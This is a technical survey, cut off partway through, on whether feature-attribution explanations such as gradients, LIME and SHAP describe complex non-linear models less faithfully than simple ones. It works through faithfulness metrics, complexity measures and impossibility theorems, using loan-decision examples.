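# Are post hoc explanations less faithful for complex non-linear models than for simple ones?

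## What a post hoc explanation is and what makes it faithful

A post hoc explanation is a description of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Most are feature attributions, which score each input feature for its part in one prediction. In a loan decision, the features might include the applicant's debts and the number of recent missed payments. People use post hoc explanations when a model has too many parts to read directly.

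Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, trained two models on HELOC, a set of 9,871 home equity records, for a benchmark of explanation methods. One is a logistic regression with a single weight for each of 23 features. The other is a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each and about 12,700 adjustable numbers in total. Suppose both models predict that an applicant for a home equity loan will default, and the bank runs the same explanation method on each model to get a list of feature scores. Anyone can check the regression's list against its weights. The network has no comparable set of weights, so it is not obvious that its list describes it equally well.

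This matters legally in the United States. A lender that turns an applicant down must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule that implements this duty, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The consumer finance regulator stressed in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, then withdrew that guidance in 2025. The duty remained in force, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, and a 2026 change to the rule left it in place.

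### The explained models

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum, y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + … + kₙxₙ. Logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve that turns it into a probability, so the log-odds stay linear in the features. An additive model replaces each weighted term with a curve, F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), so a feature's effect can be non-linear but still does not depend on the other features. These models are transparent because the formula shows what each feature contributed. However, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that correlated features make the weights of a linear model harder to interpret.

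A decision tree splits applicants at thresholds (debt above 40% of income, a missed payment in the last year) and makes the same prediction for everyone in the same final branch. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. Boosted trees are a sum of small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network sends the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. This is often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

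### How gradients, LIME and SHAP produce their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the change in the output divided by a tiny change in feature i, with the other features held fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the weight kᵢ for every applicant. For a logistic regression with predicted probability p, it is p(1 − p)kᵢ, which varies in size between applicants but always ranks the features in the same order. A network's gradients can rank the features differently for different applicants. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add the well-known weakness that a feature can change the prediction substantially and still get a score near zero if the output is flat around the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies each feature's average by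 the change in that feature's value between the two inputs.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works differently. It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the explained model near one input. In the original version, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) set out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the method first rewrites the input as a row of on/off switches z′; for a text, each switch stands for the presence of one word. It then makes altered copies of the input by switching random parts off, and runs the explained model f on every copy z. Each copy gets a weight according to its distance D from the original input x:

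πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, the region in which the explanation should hold. Finally LIME looks for the linear surrogate g(z′) = w · z′ that makes the weighted squared error

Σ πₓ(z) ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

as small as possible while using no more than K features. A Lasso regression, which pushes weak weights to zero, picks the K features, and least squares then sets their weights. Those weights are the explanation.

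For tables such as loan records, the standard software works differently, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. By default it divides the range of each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value inside that bin. The surrogate's input for each feature is one if the copy falls in the applicant's bin and zero otherwise. A LIME score on loan data therefore applies to a range, such as debt between 30% and 45% of income. Two applicants who share all their bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, while an applicant who crosses a bin boundary can get a very different explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a linear model the scores are proportional to the coefficients. They also show that certain choices of neighbourhood width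 can reduce a score to zero.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. For any subset S of the features, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. The marginal contribution of feature i to that subset is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the SHAP score is a weighted average of these contributions:

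φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and d is the number of features. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when the features are put in random order.

For any model, SHAP scores add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to φᵢ = kᵢ(xᵢ − E(xᵢ)), which is the feature's weight times the applicant's value minus the mean. So an applicant with exactly average debt gets a SHAP score of zero for debt, however heavily the model weights it.

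With 23 features there are 2²³ subsets, about 8.4 million, so software usually approximates. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, as LIME does with different weights. The software must also choose how to draw values for the absent features. It can draw them independently of the features it keeps, or draw only values that tend to occur with those features. Sarpong and Commey stress that the two choices agree in general only when the features are independent.

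Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for explaining why an applicant was rejected. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and uses the Shapley rule to divide the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons.

A model with two features shows where such scores can go wrong. Sarpong and Commey use the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. If x₁ stands for heavy debt and x₂ for missed payments, the model flags an applicant only when both are present. The value v is 0 with no features, 0 with either one alone and 1 with both. SHAP gives each feature ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

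The linear model ½x₁ + ½x₂ also outputs 1 at this input, and SHAP again returns ½ and ½. These scores describe the linear model completely, since clearing the debt lowers its output by ½. Clearing the debt lowers the product's output to zero, however, because the product contains an interaction, the part of a model's output that depends on features jointly and cannot be split into single-feature parts. The scores don't show this difference. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) lists this as a common pitfall, because both LIME and Shapley values fold interactions into their single-feature scores. Scores can also depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is (1, 0), an applicant with the debt but no missed payments, integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to x₂.

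Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP all fit a linear function to the model being explained. They differ only in the neighbourhood of inputs over which they fit it and the kind of error they minimise. The gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood, while LIME and Kernel SHAP use inputs with whole features switched off, which may be far from the applicant's own.

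### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness, which many papers call "fidelity", is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, warn that an explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks sensible to people, and still miss the model's behaviour. Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the model is right. If a lender's model relies on a postcode that has no bearing on repayment, a faithful explanation ranks the postcode among the most important features.

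Ground-truth tests, the most direct kind of measure, compare an explanation with the known contributions inside a transparent model. Agarwal and colleagues explain why the ground truth has to come from the model and not from the data. Suppose the correct labels depend on features A and B, which happen to correlate with C and D. A model can then predict very well from C and D alone. An explanation that correctly lists C and D would fail a test that takes A and B as the right answer.

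Agarwal and colleagues tested explanations of a logistic regression trained on the HELOC data, using its coefficients as ground truth. One of their scores was the rank correlation between the coefficients and each explanation across 1,000 applicants. Gradients scored 1.000, LIME 0.946, SHAP 0.291 and a random ranking 0.002. SHAP has an exact formula for linear models, and much of its low score comes from the choice of ground truth. It multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's distance from the mean on that feature, so its ranking need not match the ranking of the coefficients alone. The same test cannot be applied to the network trained on the same data, because the network has no such coefficients.

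Surrogate error applies to any model. It measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the explained model's in the neighbourhood, either as a root mean squared error (RMSE), in the units of the output, or as R², the share of the variation in the explained model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested from the start that software could estimate this error on LIME's own samples and show it to the user. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine several kinds of data, describes researchers doing much the same, using the R² of a ridge regression fitted to LIME's on/off inputs.

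This measure can be calculated for the two small models from before, with equal weight on the four on/off combinations of x₁ and x₂. The linear model is its own perfect surrogate, so its R² is 1. The best linear fit to the product is −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, which is off by ¼ on each of the four outputs, giving an RMSE of 0.25 and an R² of about 0.67. Infidelity is a closely related measure that involves no fitting. It uses the explanation's existing scores to predict how the output will change under random perturbations, then averages the squared errors.

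Removal tests mask or perturb features in the order an explanation ranks them and record how the output changes. They need neither a transparent model nor a surrogate. If the ranking is good, removing the top features should change the output a lot, and removing the bottom ones should change it only a little. Six of the eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues compared are removal tests. Pereira and colleagues benchmarked explanation methods on 32 tabular datasets using a version that replaces features with a baseline value one at a time, starting with the most important.

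The version that matters most for loan data is the prediction gap. Agarwal and colleagues add a little random noise to the k features with the highest scores, hold the rest fixed, and average the absolute change in the predicted probability:

PGI = E | f(x) − f(x′) |

PGI is the prediction gap on important features, and x′ is the noisy copy. PGU perturbs the unimportant features instead, so a low PGU is good. Both combine the results over all values of k. On the HELOC logistic regression, the gradient's ranking had a PGI of 0.076, compared with 0.045 for SHAP's ranking and 0.039 for a random ranking.

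These families can disagree. Setting one feature to zero in the two small models lowers the product's output by 1 but the linear model's by only ½. A removal test that rewards large drops therefore gives the product's explanation a higher score, even though the product's surrogate fits worse. Such reversals are one reason to doubt that faithfulness scores can be used to compare models.

### What "complex" can mean

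Whether explanations fail on complex models depends on what "complex" means, and the literature uses the word for several properties that can occur separately.

Parameter count is the easiest measure of complexity to look up and probably the least informative. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. If every unit in the loan network stayed positive for every applicant, its 12,700 parameters would compute exactly the same log-odds as one weighted sum with 23 weights and an intercept. Real networks are seldom that simple, but Chen, Gamst and Walker (2016) found in *The empirical size of trained neural networks* that standard initialisation and training produce ReLU networks far simpler than their parameter counts alone would imply.

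Curvature is how fast the gradient changes from one input to the next. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) explains that a ReLU network divides the input space into convex regions and computes a single linear function on each, so the gradient is constant inside a region and changes abruptly at the border. Many small regions around an applicant have much the same effect as strong curvature in a smooth model. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation for LIME to find.

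A model can also bend without any interaction, as an additive model does, and the distinction turns out to matter a good deal. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, measure the two separately. They first estimate one curve per feature, the average effect of that feature on the prediction. Main effect complexity is roughly the number of coefficients that a chain of straight segments needs to follow those curves, and it equals 1 for a straight line. Interaction strength is what the curves miss when added together:

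IAS = Σ ( f(x) − f₁ₛₜ(x) )² / Σ ( f(x) − f₀ )²

Here f₁ₛₜ is the sum of the single-feature curves plus a constant, and f₀ is the mean prediction. A value of zero means that the model is additive. On four standard datasets Molnar and colleagues obtained these interaction strengths:

| Model | Bike rentals | Boston housing | Superconductivity | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
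| Boosted additive model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree, depth two | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Support vector machine | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The random forest is nearly additive on the bike rental data but far from additive on the abalone data. On the superconductivity data, a tree small enough to draw by hand has almost as much interaction as the forest. The measure pools interactions of every order, so it does not distinguish a model with many pairwise interactions from one in which five features matter only in combination.

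The number of features a model uses is another separate property. The linear regression on the superconductivity data uses all 81 features, and 81 scores are tedious to read, but each score can be exact. Jumps in the output are a further property, found mainly in trees. A tree's output stays constant up to a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, even if the tree has few branches.

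A model's class is therefore a weak guide to how complex the fitted model is. Molnar and colleagues also searched for models that predict white wine quality well on a scale from 0 to 10. One they selected was a support vector machine with a kernel that allows strongly curved functions. Its measured interaction strength was 0 and its main effect complexity was 1, so in practice it behaved like a linear model. Boosted trees up to eight levels deep reached an interaction strength of 0.64 and cut the average error from 0.58 points to 0.41. The interactions that make a model hard to summarise may also make it accurate.

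Researchers disagree about how much of this matters for faithfulness. One view is that complexity itself reduces faithfulness, because any explanation short enough to read must leave out more of a model with more curvature and interactions. A rival view is that faithfulness falls when the explanation's form does not match the model's, so a list of feature scores can be exact for a large additive model but misleading for a product of two features. More sceptical researchers argue that current faithfulness scores cannot be used to compare models at all, because the same score can mean different things for a logistic regression and a neural network.

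## The view that complex models get less faithful explanations

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So if the explanation is simple enough to read and the model is not, the two must differ somewhere. Rudin also questions the value of partial agreement, since an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and a person looking at one case usually can't tell whether the explanation is wrong there.

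Even if an explanation matched a model's outputs, Rudin would not consider it faithful on that basis alone. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear term for age cannot capture a non-linear effect of age, and a regression will attribute the remaining effect to any feature that correlates with it. ProPublica's model could therefore have shown a dependence on race that COMPAS does not have.

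Rudin advises using transparent models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that these models are often as accurate as complex ones when the features are meaningful, and reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states the core of her argument as a theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a model f is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation g has K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

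For some models the gap is far larger than one input, as a counting argument shows. Take a model with 20 yes/no features whose answer to each of the 2²⁰ possible inputs (about a million) is set by a coin toss. Any fixed explanation matches about half of those answers, and its chance of matching more than three quarters is below e^(−131,000). There are only about e^(69,000) explanations of 100,000 bits or fewer (roughly 12,500 characters of text), so it is practically certain that none of them matches more than three quarters of the answers.

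Unlike a table of coin tosses, a trained model with a long program can have a very good short approximation. Suppose the loan regression from the previous section stores its 23 weights to sixteen digits. Rounding them to three decimals makes the description much shorter and changes the log-odds by at most 0.035, provided every standardised feature lies within three standard deviations of its mean. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) finds the same weakness in a related argument about AI systems that predict their data as well as possible. Kolmogorov complexity sets a minimum length for a complete and faithful explanation of such a system, but it gives no clear relation between the length of a shorter explanation and the size of its error.

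Program length also does not distinguish linear models from non-linear ones. A linear model with ten thousand unrelated weights needs a long program, while a wildly oscillating function may need only one line. Rudin's argument therefore supports a claim about models too long to read. The claim about non-linear models needs a different argument, one that covers feature attributions, which do not try to reproduce the whole model.

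### How curvature produces error

Curvature supplies that argument. Suppose the gradient of f changes by at most β times the distance between two inputs:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

Mathematicians say that such a gradient is Lipschitz with constant β. At the applicant's own input x₀, the gradient gives a linear explanation, g(x) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀). Now move in a straight line from x₀ to another input x at distance r. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from the one at the start by at most βtr. Adding up these differences along the path bounds the error:

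| f(x) − g(x) | ≤ ∫₀¹ βtr · r dt = βr²/2

A linear model has β = 0, so its explanation is exact at every distance. With β = 2, the error is at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, but it may reach 1 at a distance of 1.

The same bound applies to LIME if its surrogate uses the raw features and may keep all of them. LIME minimises the weighted squared error, so on that measure it cannot do worse than the gradient.

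This is an upper limit, and a sceptic could ask whether curvature ever forces an error on every possible linear explanation. With one feature it does, provided that the model keeps bending the same way. If the second derivative is at least m throughout the interval from x₀ − r to x₀ + r, then

f(x₀ + r) + f(x₀ − r) − 2f(x₀) ≥ mr²

For a straight line the left-hand side is zero, so the line's errors at the three points must make up the difference. Since the middle error counts twice, at least one of the three is mr²/4 or more, however the line is fitted. With several features, the same calculation applies along any direction in which the model bends steadily. This gives the complexity view solid support, because within a fixed neighbourhood, greater steady curvature means a larger unavoidable error for any linear explanation.

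Whether the explanation of a logistic regression is exact depends on which output the bank explains. The loan regression's log-odds are linear, but its predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve. For a single feature with weight k, the second derivative of that curve peaks at about 0.096k². If k is 1, a linear explanation based on the gradient can miss the probability by up to 4.8 percentage points one standard deviation away.

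A ReLU network has no finite β, because its gradient jumps at the border between two linear regions. The gradient's explanation is exact inside the applicant's region. Past the border, the error can grow in proportion to the distance beyond it, and each further border can add to the error or cancel some of it.

### The same model can be simple at one scale and complex at another

The bound contains a distance as well as a curvature, and the distance can matter just as much. Consider a model with one feature:

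f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the straight line x. Its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11, and its β is 10,000. The slope drops from 11 at x = 0 to −9 at x = 0.00314, half a wave later. It is negative at about 47% of all inputs, although the function rises overall from left to right.

Using the gradient at 0 to predict f(0.1) gives 1.1, while the true value is about 0.095. A line with slope 1 is much more accurate there. LIME with a neighbourhood many waves wide would return a slope close to 1. For a single feature, SHAP is f(x) minus the average output, which would be within 0.02 of x minus the mean of x.

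For very small changes, the slope of 11 is the more accurate one instead. Between x = 0 and x = 0.001 the output rises by 0.0094, while the slope of 11 predicts 0.011 and the slope of 1 predicts only 0.001. Each slope accurately describes the same model over a different range. This kind of curvature makes the gradient a poor guide to changes that a loan applicant could actually make, but it barely affects an explanation that averages over a wider range. Anyone who defends the complexity view therefore has to specify the scale at which they measure complexity, and papers that defend it often don't.

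### Bent decision boundaries

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi et al., 2022) examines curvature in a classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs where the output is exactly ½. It describes two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same prediction. Their gradient explanations agree if the boundary near them is smooth, but have different top features if it is intricate.

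Hill and colleagues measure the boundary's intricacy by the geodesic distance d between two of its points, which is the length of the shortest path between them along the boundary. On a flat boundary, d equals the straight-line distance, and bends make it longer. They convert d to a similarity, exp(−λd), so with λ = 1 a path of length 1 gives 0.37 and a path of length 2 gives 0.14. To compare two patients who are not on the boundary, they average this similarity over pairs of boundary points, giving more weight to points near each patient. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values from known values nearby, then estimates how uncertain one patient's explanation is, given the explanations of others.

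Their main theorem starts with a boundary made of flat pieces and bends part of one piece by a smooth, reversible map, leaving the rest in place. The similarity between any two inputs then falls, so uncertainty rises. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, apparently by mistake.) Because the theorem compares a flat piece with a bent version of it, it does not show which of two already curved boundaries gives higher uncertainty.

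In an experiment, Hill and colleagues made boosted trees simpler by penalising the number of leaves, and recorded the average uncertainty of their SHAP explanations:

| Dataset | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.665 | 1.747 | 0.250 |
| Census | 1.573 | 1.177 | 1.158 |
| Online Shoppers | 0.209 | 0.123 | 0.092 |

The score falls sharply on the German Credit data. But it takes the shape of the boundary as an input and rises when the boundary is more curved, so the experiment mainly confirms that the score works as designed. BayesSHAP, an alternative that estimates only the error from fitting the SHAP scores, hardly changed on these datasets, and on Census it was 0.037 at all three settings.

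Uncertainty in this sense is also different from unfaithfulness. In the sine model, gradients at nearby inputs are a very poor guide to the gradient at x = 0, so a score of this type should be high there, even though the gradient of 11 is exactly right. Hill and colleagues have good evidence that people should not apply one applicant's explanation to another when the boundary is intricate, but they have not shown that each explanation misdescribes the model at its own input.

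### When an explanation narrows down the model

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) offer the most ambitious theory in support of the complexity view. They conjecture that a model with useful local explanations at every data point must be simple. They prove a version of this in which an explanation's usefulness is measured by how far it narrows down what the model could be.

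The reader of the explanation begins with a class F of possible models, such as all linear functions or all decision trees of depth three or less. Learning the prediction at x₀ rules some of them out. The set that remains is

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The explanation E(f, x₀) then rules out every model that would have received a different one:

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

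Both sets usually contain infinitely many functions, so counting them is no help. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, a standard tool of learning theory that measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. Draw n inputs at random and toss a coin for each to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. Find the function in the set that matches these labels best, and average its score over many repetitions:

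Rₙ(F) = E [ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ], with the supremum over all g in F

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a value of 1 means the set contains a matching function for practically every pattern of labels, so the model could be doing almost anything on those inputs. A set with a single function has a value of 0, because a fixed function's correlation with the coin tosses is zero on average. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if Rₙ(F_explain) is strictly smaller than Rₙ(F_predict).

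The definition gives sensible results in some easy cases. An explanation that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing. Learning that a decision tree's gradient is zero rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at the applicant's value. The remaining trees fit random labels as well as the full set did, so the gradient is uninformative even for trees of depth three.

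The main theorems about feature attributions come in pairs:

| Explanation | Informative if the reader knows that f is | Not informative if the reader knows only that f is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | linear, with bounded coefficients | differentiable and within ε of such a linear function |
| Gradient | a polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients | a polynomial of any degree |
| Gradient | differentiable, with a bounded gradient and a finite known β | differentiable |
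| SHAP | a decision tree with a known maximum depth | a decision tree of any depth |

A linear function's value and gradient at one input determine the whole function, so F_explain contains only f and has zero complexity.

For differentiable functions, F_explain fits random labels just as well as F_predict does. Suppose g agrees with f at x₀ and fits the labels well. With probability one, none of the n random inputs equals x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. We can replace g with f near the centre of this ball and join the two smoothly before the edge. The resulting function has f's gradient at x₀ and g's value at all n inputs, so it fits the labels as well as g does.

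The same patch works for functions that stay within ε of a straight line, a class that includes the sine example. It also works when the size of the gradient is limited, because a small patch can still change direction abruptly. The patch fails only when the gradient cannot change quickly, which a finite β guarantees. Günther and colleagues describe the result as a scale on which gradients determine everything at β = 0, where the functions are linear, and become uninformative as β grows towards infinity.

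SHAP can also fail, though this is less obvious because it averages the model over large parts of the input space. The SHAP scores at x₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can give each of the n random inputs its own tiny leaf, away from all those shared values, and use the rest of the space to produce whatever scores and average are required.

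A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. SHAP scores add up to f(x₀) minus the average output, so the scores and the prediction together determine that average. With enough random inputs, fitting some patterns of labels takes every leaf, leaving none to correct the tree's average. F_explain therefore excludes some of the trees that fit the noise.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for explanations other than feature attributions. A weak counterfactual, which is a single changed input that would have received the other decision, is informative for shallow trees but not when trees can have any depth. A guarantee that every input within a certain distance gets the same decision is informative in both cases, because it describes a whole region.

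This suggests a way to make gradient explanations informative. A developer could supply a locally stable explanation, meaning one that comes with a radius r, a number δ and a guarantee that within r of the applicant, the explanation changes by at most δ times the distance between inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that locally stable gradient explanations are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. For gradients, the guarantee is the earlier curvature condition with δ in place of β, applied only within the ball of radius r around the applicant. It therefore also limits the linear explanation's error in that ball to δr²/2.

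They find it hard to imagine that current local methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

### Informative is not the same as faithful

These theorems do not show that explanations of complex models are inaccurate. The gradient of the sine model at x = 0 is exactly 11, so an explanation that reports 11 is accurate. But a reader who knows only that the model stays within 0.01 of some line cannot infer anything from that gradient about the model at other inputs.

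Additive models are a clearer example. If gⱼ is the curve for feature j, SHAP gives that feature exactly gⱼ(xⱼ) − E(gⱼ(Xⱼ)), its true contribution relative to the average. Günther and colleagues call these models the prime example of a class for which SHAP should count as successful. But they prove that SHAP is not informative if each curve may be a decision tree of any depth, because the scores, though exact, do not make the set of possible models any less complex.

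The theorems also depend on what the reader knows about the model, not on how complex that particular model is. If a model is linear, a reader who knows this can recover all of it from one prediction and one gradient, but the same explanation is uninformative to a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable. The negative theorems hold for every f in the class, including the linear ones. Günther and colleagues chose this approach because, in learning theory, classes have proved easier to reason about than individual functions. But the theorems therefore compare states of knowledge, while the question of whether explanations fit networks worse than regressions is a comparison between models.

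The framework also doesn't measure how informative an explanation is, only whether it is informative. The sine model's gradient is informative to a reader who knows that it never exceeds 11 and that the model's β is at most 10,000. Yet at a distance of 0.1, the curvature bound allows an error of 50, even though the model's outputs at points that far apart differ by only about 0.1. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave to future work the question of which values of β still permit practically useful explanations.

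They also discuss the objection that an explanation is supposed to account for one decision, so perhaps nobody should expect it to reveal the rest of the model. They answer that all practical methods probe the model at other inputs, so each explanation does restrict what the model can be. This restriction is also the only formal basis they see for judging a method. They add that the negative results extend to any number of explanations.

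That answer is persuasive for an outside auditor who sees only predictions and explanations. It is less persuasive for the bank's own developers, who know the model's architecture and size, not just that it is differentiable, and can run it on any input. Networks with 12,700 adjustable numbers are a much smaller class than all differentiable functions, and the theorems in the table do not settle whether explanations are informative for that class.

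### What people infer from the scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) come closer to addressing faithfulness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, because they ask whether a feature's score supports a correct conclusion about the model near the applicant, such as whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference input. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. A method can be linear in this sense even when the model is not. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

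The theorem needs two assumptions. Let δ be the size of the changes that the user cares about in feature j.

1. Feature j can take every value in some interval that extends beyond δ on both sides of the applicant's value, and the baseline gives positive probability to the part of that interval more than δ away.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, it contains every model that follows this behaviour while feature j is within δ of the applicant's value, whatever the other features are, and that is piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere.

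A user might apply a rule to the scores to decide between the two behaviours, for example "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". The rule's specificity is its worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour holds, and its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the second holds. Under the two assumptions, no rule's specificity and sensitivity can add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

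A small case shows how this happens. Let x be a standardised credit feature with a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the applicant have x = 0.5. Compare two models:

- Model A is f(x) = x. Its average output is 0 and its output for the applicant is 0.5, so SHAP gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.
- Model B is f(x) = 3x below zero and f(x) = −x above zero. Its average output is −1 and its output for the applicant is −0.5, so SHAP gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5.

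Raising x by 0.1 raises A's output by 0.1 and lowers B's by the same amount, but both models get the same score. Completeness makes the score depend on the average over the whole baseline, so a change in the model far from the applicant can offset any change nearby. The gradient avoids this problem here, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature, though these may have to be very small, as in the sine model.

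Han and colleagues had already proved that every attribution method based on perturbing the input fails to match the model in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that in their own theorem the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a single pair of awkward models is enough to prove it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, and with a baseline for which the average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline has an average x of 0 and an average x² of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws.

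They then tested trained networks, using small ReLU networks on five tabular datasets and convolutional networks on three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and sampled 20 test examples. To find the network's true behaviour, they made 20 copies of each example with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on all of them. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

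Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular results were better because networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple. They also note that every method recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly. Both points fit the complexity view, but the experiment cannot establish it because the image and tabular tasks also differed in their data and architecture. In the image tasks, each feature was a single pixel, and SHAP needed a coarser approximation that blocks out groups of pixels. Isolating the effect of complexity would require varying it while keeping the data and features the same.

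Despite this failure, it is still possible to learn how the networks behave. Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the model many times answers such questions reliably if its output cannot change too fast. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs give perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90%.

Complete and linear methods fail on simpler models than the complexity view would suggest. Model B is two straight lines with one bend between them, and the polynomials in the average-case result can be as simple as a parabola. None of these models contains an interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes a neural network that scores groups of features, treats the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a result about highly non-linear functions and calls it unsurprising that a linear description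 cannot fit them. That reading understates the theorem, because the counterexamples need little non-linearity.

*Sum-of-Parts* also proves impossibility theorems, which show that standard feature attribution fails even on extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proves a positive result for explanations that give one score to a whole group, so in this case changing the form of the explanation helps even though the function stays the same.

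## The view that mismatch, not complexity, lowers faithfulness

The rival view holds that an explanation fails where the model has structure the explanation cannot express, however simple or complex the model is otherwise. Han and colleagues supply a formal core for this idea. Let G be the set of functions that an explanation can express, such as all linear functions. The distance from the explained model f to G is the worst error made by the best candidate:

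d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) ]

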